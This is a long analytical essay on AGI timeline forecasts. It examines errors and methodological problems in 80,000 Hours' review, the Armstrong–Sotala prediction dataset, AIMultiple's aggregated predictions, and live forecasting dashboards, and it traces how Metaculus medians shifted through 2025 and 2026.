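Todd now notes that both dates rose by two years. The median went from about six years away to about seven, so the forecast date moved later by more than the time that had passed. Recalculating the chance of AGI by 2030 the same way as before lowers it from about 44% to about 31%.

The page's summary table still lists 2027 for Metaculus, dated January 2025, and the caption to the main graph still describes an estimate that fell from 50 years to five. A reader who looks only at the table will miss the reversal. Correcting the table would give Metaculus the same date as Samotsvety and leave the middle 25% date at 2029, so Todd's overall conclusion would still hold.

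80,000 Hours also still opens with the claim that every group shortened its estimates in recent years. The Metaculus median has shortened since 2020, when it was 50 years away, but not in the latest year. The review includes only one forecast from the XPT superforecasters, so it gives no evidence that theirs changed. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a newer panel of superforecasters about AGI, but the review does not include their answers.

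Todd's description of company leaders has aged less visibly because it still gives their AGI forecast as "2–5 years", without a starting date. A reader in March 2025 would have taken that to mean 2027 to 2030, but by September 2026 it meant 2028 to 2031. The forecast appears to have moved a year and a half later, although nobody revised it.

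## What do large collections of individual predictions show?

Other compilers have gathered hundreds or thousands of dated remarks like those of Todd's company leaders. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used an early collection of 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature to compile it for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Only 95 of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

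### From statements to dates

The 95 predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year using these rules:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the source gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the source gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it unchanged, because the list contained about as many of one as of the other.

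Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgment about whether the speaker meant a range or an end date. AI Impacts later pointed out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean nearly the same thing, but the rules for interpreting such phrases could date them 50 years apart.

The resulting dates commonly differed by 50 years between experts. Armstrong and Sotala used them to test two popular theories about AI predictions. The first is that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of its end. The lifespan estimates were rough. A calculation in *ai timeline predictions are we getting better*, a forum discussion of the data, assumed that everyone lives to 80 and that anyone already older has no years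 left. Still, AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait (−0.017), which also counts against the theory.

The second theory is that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The data gave this theory some support, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions falling 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert result weak evidence of a preference for that range.

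They were more troubled by how similar the two groups looked, and concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. This comparison is weak because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed, which rules out almost every long-range prediction, whether or not an expert made it.

### The misread column

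The finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. One of the eight columns for how each person had reached a prediction was "expert authority", and it was marked for exactly 62 predictions, the number that the 2012 paper attributed to experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on a mistake.

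"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition alone and non-experts who deferred to experts. Experts who gave a model or an argument went into the other group. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups, and the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts. Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, though another 30 or so were doubtful for other reasons. The labels therefore overlapped considerably with real expertise, but not closely enough to show that experts and non-experts predict alike.

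Armstrong supplied new figures, based on an edited version of the data that sorted people by field:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were extremely sparse, but the groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI within 10 to 25 years. As with Todd's five groups, the table doesn't show whether the difference comes from better understanding or self-selection.

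Armstrong still saw a tendency in every group except "others" to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The cluster is less striking than in the original data, where 36% of all predictions fell in a ten-year window. In the edited data, the same share spans about fifteen years.

The abstract of *How we're predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2015), a reprint published before the correction, repeats the claim about experts. Anyone who finds the paper in this reprint could easily miss the error.

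Their other argument about experts uses research on expertise rather than the spreadsheet. That research suggests that people become good at tasks that are repetitive and give quick feedback. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is a one-off task, and most forecasters will wait decades to find out whether they were right.

### What AI Impacts changed

The edited data came from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, first published in 2015, which has 65 predictions instead of 95. AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries collected in a biased way, and some that weren't about general AI. It also removed surveys, because the original list had counted a large survey's summary result as one prediction, and added a few predictions missing from the original.

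These changes left the median of Armstrong's dates at 2030 and moved the mean from 2040 to 2046. The mean is not very informative because a few very distant dates raise it.

AI Impacts also recoded the statements to avoid midpoints. For each one, it recorded the latest year by which the person implied AI was less likely than not, the earliest year by which they implied it was more likely than not, or both. Someone who says "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first. The median was 2033 for the first measure and 2037 for the second.

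The new coding has its own weakness, because it depends on which year a person happens to mention. If someone expects AI in 2020 but answers "yes" when asked whether it will exist in 2060, the coding records 2060. The second median is therefore an upper limit on when people thought AI would become likely.

The most useful result for anyone reading a list of predictions is a comparison with surveys. AI Impacts matched several surveys with public statements by similar people, including these:

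| Survey | Median in the survey | Median in comparable public statements |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers interviewed by Alexander Kruel | 2062 | 2051 |
| AGI researchers interviewed by Kruel | 2031 | 2033 |
| Attendees at the 2009 AGI conference | 2040 | 2033 |
| William Bainbridge's survey, mostly of people outside AI | 2085 | 2062 |

About half of the surveys gave later dates than the public statements, and the rest roughly agreed with them. AI Impacts put the overall difference at around a decade. People who volunteer a prediction are more likely to have something exciting to say or an agenda to promote, whereas surveys also reach people who would never have raised the subject. The true difference may be larger, since the coding can only make the dates in public statements look too late. But the groups are small and roughly matched, so the decade is a rough estimate.

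### How AIMultiple counts to 10,000

AIMultiple is a commercial research firm that has kept its page on AGI predictions running since mid-2017. It also sells premium access to data and uses the page to advertise its business automation services. The 2024 edition, AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?*, advertised "1700 expert opinions". Later editions raised the count and changed the answer:

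| Edition | Predictions in the title | Headline date for AGI | Where most surveys put the 50% date | Date given for the 2023 AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 8,590 | Around 2040 from surveys, around 2030 from entrepreneurs | 2040–2061 | 2040 |
| February 2026 | 9,800 | 2040s from surveys, around the 2030s from community forecasts, a few years from entrepreneurs | 2040–2061 | 2040 |
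| November 2026 | 10,000 | Late 2020s to early 2030s | 2047–2061 | 2047 |

The 8,590 is the sum of 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 participants in Metaculus questions, and 12 named individuals. Dilmegani doesn't show this sum, but his numbers add up exactly.

Many of the survey respondents gave no prediction of the kind he reports. He counts everyone who responded to the 2023 and 2022 surveys, but only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 and 356 of the 738 in 2022 gave usable answers to the question about high-level machine intelligence. Counting only those answers would lower his total by almost 1,450.

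Dilmegani's total also seems to count some people twice. The eight surveys on the May 2025 page that asked for a date have 4,932 respondents, 356 fewer than his total. Our World in Data's chart of the 2022 survey covers exactly 356 people. He may have added the chart as a separate survey, although its respondents were already among the 2022 survey's 738.

The Metaculus number adds up the participants in four questions, two of which had about 1,500 each, so anyone who answered all four is counted four times. It is fair to call these "predictions," but 8,590 is not a count of experts.

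### The weighted averages

AIMultiple's chart separates individual predictions, scientific surveys, and prediction markets. For each category, Dilmegani plots the weighted average of all the predictions made in a given year. The November 2026 edition draws on 18 individuals, 10 papers, and three platforms, but doesn't explain the weights.

Weighting by the number of participants would be the obvious choice. Three Metaculus forecasts from August 2026 show what that would do:

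| Question | Participants | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI | 1,800 | 2028 |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | 180 | 2029 |
| First general AI | 1,900 | 2033 |

The weighted average is between 2030 and 2031, which isn't the forecast for any of the three events. Without the easiest question, it would be close to 2033. The average would also fall if more people answered the easiest question, even if nobody changed their forecast.

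Kalshi's forecast is harder to include. The page reports that Kalshi's traders give OpenAI a 45% chance of achieving AGI by 2030. Converting that into an expected year requires assumptions about what happens after 2030 and about every other company, and AIMultiple does not state the ones it made.

The line for scientific surveys has a similar problem. In May 2026, a reader asked why the chart shows scientists expecting AGI in 2045 at its 2012 point but in 2068 at its 2018 point. Sıla Ermut, who researched the page with Dilmegani, suggested that researchers had come to appreciate how difficult general intelligence is.

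A simpler explanation is that the two points come from different surveys. The 2045 figure is apparently the midpoint of Müller and Bostrom's range of 2040 to 2050. The 2068 figure is Gruetzemacher's median for AI that can do 99% of paid human tasks, which is a very demanding milestone. The chart is not evidence that anyone's expectations moved by 23 years.

### Two answers on one page

The May 2025 and February 2026 editions gave separate headline answers for researchers and entrepreneurs. In November 2026, Dilmegani replaced these with one range, the late 2020s to early 2030s, which fits the platforms and most of the entrepreneurs but none of the major surveys. In his conclusion, he attributes the early dates "especially" to entrepreneurs. Favouring this group is odd, because he also warns that entrepreneurs are more optimistic than researchers and benefit from interest in AI.

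The headline date on AIMultiple's page can move a decade earlier while the survey dates on the same page move later. The lower end of the survey range rose from 2040 to 2047 because AIMultiple corrected its date for the 2023 survey. AIMultiple had also added the LEAP panel, whose experts gave a median of 2050. The earlier headline of "around 2040" for researchers probably came from the uncorrected date, since no other recent survey on the page had a median near 2040.

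All three editions say that "AGI is inevitable according to most AI experts". The page's only direct evidence on this is a 2019 survey, which had 32 respondents according to the May 2025 edition. Since 21% of them said the singularity would never occur, the survey supports "most" but hardly supports "inevitable".

### Old forecasts with new dates

AIMultiple's page reports that Samotsvety updated its AGI forecast in January 2026. Compare the entry with the group's post of January 2023:

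| | AIMultiple, "January 2026" | Samotsvety, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 8 | 8 |
| 10% date | 2026 | 2026 |
| 50% date | 2041 | 2041 |
| 90% date | 2164 | 2164 |
| Earlier forecast, by about 2042 | 32% | 32% |
| Earlier forecast, by 2100 | 73% | 73% |

AIMultiple's footnote also cites the title of the 2023 post. This is almost certainly the same forecast with the wrong year. The mistake makes a forecast from two months after ChatGPT's release look recent, and it turns a 10% chance of AGI within three years into a 10% chance within the current year.

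The last date, 2164, was unreliable even in the original. Samotsvety calculated it by averaging the dates by which members gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving, so it covers only the six who thought AGI would ever become that likely. AIMultiple's version, a "90% probability that we reach AGI by 2164", therefore leaves out the members who thought the probability would never reach 90%.

The page also lists Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, as predicting 2040, but he was joking. In 2021, a reader pointed out that Winston had noted that people had been predicting human-level AI in 20 years for the past 50 years, and had then said, "with a knife at my throat, I would say 20 years". Dilmegani agreed that he should have read the source more carefully and tried to explain it better. The page still lists 2040 five years later, which adds another example of the habit that Armstrong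 and Sotala were studying.

Updates have also introduced errors. Until February 2026, the page listed Kurzweil's date as revised from 2045 to 2032, but the November 2026 edition lists only 2045. In May 2025, Dilmegani wrote that newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take a person nearly an hour, and that this length doubled about every seven months. The November edition repeats both statements but names Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 instead, even though 18 months of doubling at that rate would have made the length about six times greater.

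### A singularity within six months

In September 2025, a blog reposted a *Popular Mechanics* article under the headline *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025). The article covered AIMultiple's analysis of 8,590 predictions, in which the main date from surveys was around 2040.

The six-month figure came from one person, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. AIMultiple's May 2025 edition said that he "expects singularity by 2026", and in mid-2025 the start of 2026 was about half a year away. The article, which mediastreet.ie also reprinted, puts Amodei at one end of the range of predictions, with "about 6 more months or so". A few paragraphs later it quotes AIMultiple's date of 2040 for researchers. The headline attributed one chief executive's prediction to "scientists" and left out the rest of the range.

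AIMultiple's article uses "singularity" and "AGI" interchangeably, which simplified its headline. The article defines the singularity as the point where machines surpass human intelligence, which sounds far more dramatic than a system that can match people at most tasks.

A web crawler's record from between October 2025 and January 2026 lists the original Popular Mechanics article under the title *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months*. Both headlines fit a countdown to the start of 2026, so the editors probably shortened the wait as that date approached, without a new forecast. By February 2026, AIMultiple had moved Amodei's date to 2027. The mediastreet.ie reprint also lacks the sentence that names AIMultiple, so its readers can't look up the analysis behind the six-month figure.

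Live Science, like Popular Mechanics, led with the earliest date. Its article *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* covered an edition from February 2025 and reported that scientists generally expected AGI before 2040, 20 years earlier than they used to. But AIMultiple's survey range was 2040 to 2061. The 20-year figure also relied on the uncorrected date for the 2023 survey. With the correct date of 2047, the shift from 2060 is 13 years.

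### What more predictions add

More predictions reduce the error that comes from asking only a few people. They do nothing about errors that the forecasters share. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*, then an average of *n* forecasts is only as accurate as an average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Nobody knows the right value of *r* here, but suppose it is 0.2. Then 1,700 forecasts are worth 4.99 independent forecasts, and 10,000 are worth 5.00. On that assumption, AIMultiple's growth since 2024 has added almost nothing to the accuracy of an average.

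The formula is generous because it assumes that all the forecasters are predicting the same event and share no bias. AIMultiple's predictions concern many different events, and its individual forecasts are mostly volunteered statements, the kind that AI Impacts found to run about a decade earlier than surveys.

A large collection can still be useful if readers can examine its entries. The MIRI data helped test the theory about lifespans and showed that AGI researchers expect earlier dates than other AI researchers. Grace could find the mistake in the spreadsheet because it was public. AIMultiple offers a free download of 274 data points for all the charts and tables on its page, but reserves the more detailed data for paying subscribers.

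Checking predictions against events would add more than collecting further dates. *2025 in ai predictions*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, marks predictions as correct or incorrect. One commenter there suggested publishing each forecaster's record, including the share of predictions that came true and how often the misses were too early or too late. Such records would be most informative about short-range predictions, since few of the dates predicted decades ahead have arrived.

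## How do live dashboards combine questions from forecasting platforms?

AIMultiple's page falls out of date between editions. A live dashboard avoids this by taking its numbers directly from the forecasting sites. The AGI Timelines Dashboard from Goodheart Labs does this for five questions and combines the forecasts into one line. Nathan Young probably developed it, since *Nathan Young*, a page in an archive of the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the blog crediting him with "an AGI timelines forecasting dashboard".

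Three of the dashboard's five feeds are Metaculus questions, and the other two come from Manifold and Kalshi. The dashboard doesn't include researcher surveys, models such as Cotra's, or statements by experts or executives. *Timeline*, a list of AGI predictions on a personal website, records that on 23 May 2026 the combined median was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. The 2023 researcher survey had a median of 2047, so including it would probably have made the combined median later.

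### Five questions about different events

| Feed | What counts as success | What the feed supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a text-based Turing test, works out ambiguous pronouns, does well at school mathematics and learns *Montezuma's Revenge* | A full curve |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and also meets conditions on robotics, knowledge and programming | A full curve |
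| Metaculus, long adversarial Turing test | An AI passes for human for at least two hours, against judges who know how AI systems tend to fail | A full curve |
| Manifold | An AI passes a high-quality adversarial Turing test | A probability for each year |
| Kalshi | An AI passes a Turing test before 2030 | One probability |

If the dashboard uses Manifold's large Turing test market, as assumed in the Manifold entry, all five questions require an AI to pass a Turing test, and three of them require nothing else. The combined line is therefore closer to a forecast of when AI can pass for a person in conversation than of when it can do most people's jobs.

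Even that description doesn't fit the general AI question, which also has a robotics condition. Suppose an AI meets every other condition in 2028, but no robot can assemble the model car until 2036. Four of the questions would resolve in 2028 and the fifth in 2036. Nobody could then judge whether a combined forecast of 2031 was right, because it wasn't a forecast of either event.

Mixing definitions also distorts the interval around the line. Suppose everyone is certain that AI will pass the Turing test in 2028 and that a robot will build the car in 2034. Averaging the two forecasts gives a 50% chance of "AGI" by 2028 and a 100% chance by 2034. The chart would show six years of uncertainty even though everyone is certain of both dates. Some of the 16-year interval from 2027 to 2043 presumably comes from differences in wording, but the combined forecast doesn't show how much.

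### How is the combined line calculated?

No explanation or code from Goodheart Labs seems to be readily available, so it is unclear how its dashboard combines the questions. The formula can't be inferred from the 2031 result either, because the three Metaculus questions had medians of 2028, 2029 and 2033 in August 2026, and almost any reasonable average would fall near 2030 or 2031.

The weights would matter more if the feeds' forecasts diverged. If the dashboard counts each question equally, each of the about 180 forecasters on the long Turing test has roughly ten times as much influence as each of the 1,900 on general AI. Weighting by the number of forecasters would remove this imbalance but, as with AIMultiple's averages, would favour the most popular questions. Readers can download the data from Goodheart Labs to try their own weights or leave out a question they consider irrelevant.

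### Converting a market price into a date

Kalshi's market is the hardest feed to combine with the others because it has only one deadline, and someone has to decide what the curve looks like after that date.

Suppose that in August 2026 the market gives a 20% chance that AI will pass the test before 2030, about 3.4 years away. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that AI still hasn't passed the test after *t* years, so *S*(3.4) = 0.8. The median is the time at which *S*(*t*) falls to 0.5.

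The simplest assumption is an exponential curve, with a constant yearly chance of success:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

Setting *S*(3.4) to 0.8 gives *λ* = 0.066, or a chance of about 6.4% a year. The median is ln 2/*λ*, or 10.6 years away, in 2037.

Another curve also passes through the market's one known point:

*S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/13.6)

Here the yearly rate of success is 1/(13.6 + *t*), so it starts at about 7.4%. It falls to half that after 13.6 years, in 2040, when the curve reaches 50%.

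The chance of success could also rise over time, for instance because AI speeds up its own development. If the yearly rate starts at zero and grows linearly, *S*(*t*) = e^(−0.0193*t*²), and the median is only six years away. This case is rather extreme, since the rate surely isn't zero today, but it fits the price just as well.

| Assumption about the yearly chance | Chance before 2030 | Median date | 90% date |
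|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from zero | 20% | 2032 | 2037 |
| Stays constant | 20% | 2037 | 2061 |
| Falls over time | 20% | 2040 | About 2149 |

The same Kalshi price fits curves whose medians are eight years apart and whose 90% dates are more than a century apart. Whoever draws the chart has to choose between these curves, and Kalshi traders haven't bet on which one is right. A dashboard could avoid this choice by plotting the market as a single point, 20% at the start of 2030, and comparing it with the curves from other sources at that date.

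### Keeping the questions separate

Estimating a timeline takes fewer assumptions when markets cover several deadlines. In February 2025 the blogger Ånestrand tried to collect every question about the arrival of AGI on Metaculus and the prediction markets, including a Manifold series with a separate market for each year. Traders in that series gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. These prices give the probability of AGI by several dates directly. They also imply that, if AGI had not already arrived, its chance of arriving was about 21% in each of 2026 and 2027 and about 19% in 2028.

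Ånestrand expected the curve to rise more slowly after 2029. If AGI had not arrived by then, it would probably be harder to build than people had thought, and governments would have had more time to regulate it or agree to pause. This supports the falling-chance assumption, and so the later date in the Kalshi example.

The post did not merge the questions into one forecast. Manifold's traders gave roughly even odds of AGI before 2028, while the Metaculus median was mid-2030. Ånestrand thought the questions' different criteria might explain the gap. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI and its risks, the post also expresses the same doubt as 80,000 Hours, that a system meeting the Metaculus criteria could replace human workers.

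Another comparison in the post shows how a merged line can conflate an announcement of AGI with its achievement. Traders on Kalshi gave a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2025, and those on Polymarket, another real-money market, gave 27%. Manifold traders gave a 14% chance that anyone would achieve AGI that year. If traders on all three sites held the same beliefs, at least 10 percentage points of Kalshi's 24% must have reflected the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI without anyone achieving it by Manifold's definition. Ånestrand suggested that OpenAI might make such an announcement to promote its technology.

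Metaculus also keeps its questions separate in its AGI collection, which Longterm Wiki describes as covering timelines, capabilities and related developments. A reader who sees 2028 next to 2033 has a reason to look up how the questions differ. Readers still have to decide for themselves which question matters, and someone in a hurry may just pick the one with the most forecasters.

Metaculus combines questions in its AGI Readiness Index to produce a score from −100 to 100 instead of a date. The index covers eight subjects, including AI legislation and incident reporting. Its authors choose the weights and invite criticism of them. A score like this is easier to defend than a combined date because readers are unlikely to mistake it for a forecast of one event.

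### What live updating adds

Ånestrand told readers of the post to check the live figures instead of relying on the ones in the text. Thirteen months later, a copy of the general AI question saved by Longterm Wiki had a median of September 2032, about two years later than the median in the post. A live feed would have picked up this change automatically. It would also have updated the 80,000 Hours summary table, which still shows an old Metaculus date next to newer text.

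Frequent updates are less useful when the changes are mostly noise. *Timeline* gives the February 2026 median for the same question as November 2033, so by mid-March the forecast date had moved about 14 months earlier. Forecasters may have been responding partly to new AI systems, but a reader who checks the dashboard once can't tell whether the latest value is typical of recent weeks.

Unlike a dated review, a live page also replaces its old forecasts with new ones. Anyone who wants to test its accuracy needs a record of what it showed at the time, either from the downloadable data or from a saved copy.

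### Thin markets

The reliability of a live price depends on the trading behind it. According to Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* post on Astral Codex Ten, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly trading volume in early 2026. He complains that the markets offer little on the questions behind important disagreements, such as whether scaling will lead to AGI, partly because many of these questions are long-range or hard to settle.

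Small errors in price change the date a lot. If the yearly chance is constant, a price of 15% in the Kalshi example gives a median of 2041, while 25% gives late 2034. In a market with little trading, one buyer might move the price by those 10 percentage points.

Other traders may have little reason to correct it. Suppose they all think AI has a 6% chance of passing the test but want a return of 5% a year on money they can't use until 2030. A bet against success pays $1 if AI fails, which they think is 94% likely, so it is worth about 80 cents to them today. They will bet against success only if the price of success is above 20%, and bet on it only if the price is below about 5%. Any price in between could persist, so the implied median could be anywhere from 2037 to 2072. A site that pays interest on stakes would narrow this range.

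The price also depends on how the site will settle the question. On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the written criteria. *Mantic Monday* describes a market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars, in which Kalshi accepted the first number from *The New York Times* and kept it after the newspaper reported a higher one the next day. A market on the Turing test could face a similar dispute if a company claimed a pass and independent judges later rejected it. Traders who foresee this will bet on the ruling, so the price may not exactly reflect what they expect of the technology.

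Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts, rates each question from one to five stars to warn readers about weak sources. The rating depends on the platform, the number of forecasts and, for markets, how much money is available for trading. According to *Introducing Metaforecast*, volunteers familiar with the platforms estimated the ratings, and actual track records should make them less subjective. AGI questions will be slow to benefit because so few of them have resolved.

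### Changing participants

Metaculus has no thin-trading problem, but newcomers can shift its forecasts. Its general AI question had about six times as many forecasters in August 2026 as in October 2022, so some of the change in the median may have come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes how people might deliberately cause this problem in another live index. If a hundred partisans joined Metaculus and gave the most pessimistic answers possible, they might skew the result. Metaculus replied that it has good security and that medians resist such attacks better than means.

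New forecasters shift a median more when the question has fewer forecasters. Suppose 100 people who expect AGI very soon join the long Turing test question, which has 180 forecasters. If every forecast has the same weight, the new median will be at the old 22nd percentile. On the general AI question, the same 100 people would move it only to the 47th. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers would have somewhat more influence than this. A dashboard that counts the two questions equally is therefore much easier to shift through the smaller one.

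### When a question resolves

A dashboard of live questions loses its inputs over time. Kalshi's market must end by 2030. The Metaculus questions can stay open longer, but they may resolve late if nobody runs the necessary tests. The general AI question, for example, requires 90% accuracy on the first attempt at APPS, a set of programming problems. When Ånestrand checked, the available result was GPT-4's 22%, and most of the best models had no published score.

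The easiest question will probably resolve first, and a dashboard must then either drop it or keep it. The simple average of the three Metaculus medians, 2028, 2029 and 2033, is 2030. If an AI meets the "weakly general" criteria and the dashboard drops that question, the average of the other two is 2031, so the chart would show AGI moving a year further away on the day an AI passed one of the tests. If the dashboard keeps the question, its combined curve will include a 100% chance that "AGI" has already arrived, while the other questions remain open.

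## Have forecast dates for AGI kept getting earlier?

Most groups that have forecast more than once now give earlier dates than they gave in 2020 or 2022. 80,000 Hours goes further and opens its review of expert forecasts with the claim that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. The movement hasn't been steady, though. The Metaculus median was 2030 in February 2025, rose by more than three years within a year, and by July 2026 had fallen by only about a third of that increase.

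### Researcher surveys

The AI Impacts surveys fit the claim best. Their organisers have asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) four times, and each round has produced an earlier date than the one before, according to the series in Portfolio:

| Survey round | Median date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

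Portfolio summarises this as a fall in the forecast wait for AGI from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years are just time that passed between the forecasts, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. It moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, although the wait fell by eight, and the other 17 years of movement came after 2022.

The largest change came between the survey rounds before and after ChatGPT's release, when the forecast date moved 12 years earlier, from 2059 to 2047. Grace and colleagues count the change as 13 years, which implies that the date in the 2022 round was 2060 rather than 2059.

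The date for automating all occupations has also moved earlier, from 2116 in the 2023 round to 2098 in the latest one. It is still 56 years later than the date for HLMI, compared with 69 years in 2023.

The survey's latest answers predate most of the changes of opinion described below, so they can't show whether researchers moved their dates later in 2025, as forecasters on Metaculus did. The median forecast date was 18 years away when researchers answered, but only about 16 years away when the results came out in September 2026.

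### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus records forecasts much more often. The table shows the 2022 medians given earlier and more recent forecasts for the same question of when the first general AI system will be publicly announced.

| Date of reading | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 2058 | About 36 |
| July 2022 | 2040 | About 18 |
| October 2022 | 2039 | About 17 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
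| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.2 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 |

The readings for the start of 2025 and for January 2026 come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, 2026), which describes the change between them as a two-and-a-half-year extension. The median moved more than those two readings show, because in the February 2025 copy of the Metaculus page it was 15 months earlier than at the start of the year. By January 2026, it was three years and seven months later than in February 2025.

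The 25% and 75% dates also moved later. In February 2025, forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. By late October, those dates were October 2028 and June 2045, according to figures shown beside a related question by Anthony (2020). The 75% date had moved seven years in eight months, more than twice as far as the median. Forecasters now thought a long delay was more likely, but they still saw a substantial chance of AGI within a few years.

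The forecast for the easier question, about "weakly general" AI, also moved later. In July 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2 May 2027. By early April 2026, it was 11 April 2028, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki. The forecast date moved eleven months later in nine months, so the milestone remained about two years away.

### A date or a waiting time?

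A forecast date can move later while the wait stays the same. Given only to the year, the Metaculus median was 2031 in December 2024 and 2033 in February 2026. Counting to the middle of each year, the waits are 6.5 and 7.4 years, so the change could be reported either as a two-year delay or as AGI still being about seven years away. The more exact dates in the table show the wait growing from about six and a half years to nearly eight. Forecasts therefore lengthened by either measure, but by much less when measured as a wait.

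Conversely, someone who has always expected AGI in 2040 will report a wait that is one year shorter each year, even though their forecast date hasn't changed.

In the caption to its main chart, 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus estimate of the wait for AGI fell from 50 years to five in four years. Counting from 2020, the forecast date moved from 2070 to 2029 or 2030. The passage of time accounts for only four of the 45 years by which the wait shortened, and the rest reflects a forecast date about 40 years earlier.

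Its choice of end point is a bigger problem. A five-year wait matches the February 2025 reading, the shortest in the table, but by January 2026 the wait was nearly eight years. The caption also calls the estimate a mean, although Metaculus displays a median. With such a long tail, a mean would be later.

### How much should the date slip if nothing happens?

Forecast dates should move later whenever AGI fails to arrive, even if forecasters learn nothing else. A curve that gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by a certain day loses that 25% once the day has passed without it, and the remaining 75% has to be rescaled to 100%. If *F* is the probability that the old curve gave to dates already past, the new median is the date at which the old curve reaches

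*F* + (1 − *F*)/2

With *F* at 25%, that is 62.5%. The February 2025 curve gave exactly 25% to the period up to October 2026. Drawing straight lines between its published points shows what non-arrival alone would have done to the median:

| | Median from non-arrival alone | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Late 2031 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | Mid-2032 | November 2033 |
| July 2026 | Late 2033 | October 2032 |

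The dates in the middle column are probably somewhat too late, because the real curve flattens gradually instead of following straight lines. Even so, the absence of any AGI announcement is enough to explain roughly half of the lengthening of timelines by October 2025. The other half suggests that forecasters had become more pessimistic.

By July 2026 that extra pessimism had gone. The median was still two and a half years later than in February 2025, but updating the February 2025 forecast only on the fact that AGI hadn't arrived in the following 17 months would have moved the median by about as much, or possibly slightly more.

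### Why forecasts contracted and then lengthened in 2025

Wiblin attributes the shortening of timelines to OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They could do many things that earlier models had failed at badly. The heads of the leading AI companies made bold predictions in early 2025, and a scenario called *AI 2027* attracted a huge audience that spring.

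The models then disappointed in several ways. Developers had trained them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and coding, and hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. It mostly didn't, and models that had become much better at mathematics still could not book a flight or organise an event. Wiblin reports that a senior employee at an AI company had seen this carry-over as one possible route to very rapid progress, and moved his own forecast later when it didn't happen.

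Analysts also came to think that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think, which is expensive because the cost recurs with every question. Developers could go from no thinking time to about a minute, but the world did not have enough chips for ten or a hundred minutes in ordinary use. The gain therefore looked unrepeatable.

More training of the same kind seemed unlikely to make up the difference. A model may reason for hundreds of pages and then get feedback only on whether its final answer was right, not on which steps helped or hurt. Toby Ord, whose analyses Wiblin relies on, estimated that this training might be a millionth as efficient as training a model to predict the next word.

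Some older doubts also became more prominent. AI was impressive in demonstrations but had changed most workplaces much less than people expected. It didn't learn on the job as a new employee does. And even if AI took over all the coding at an AI company, the staff's other work might still hold up the research.

Wiblin was not very confident in this explanation. AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method reached diminishing returns, and he thought they might do so again.

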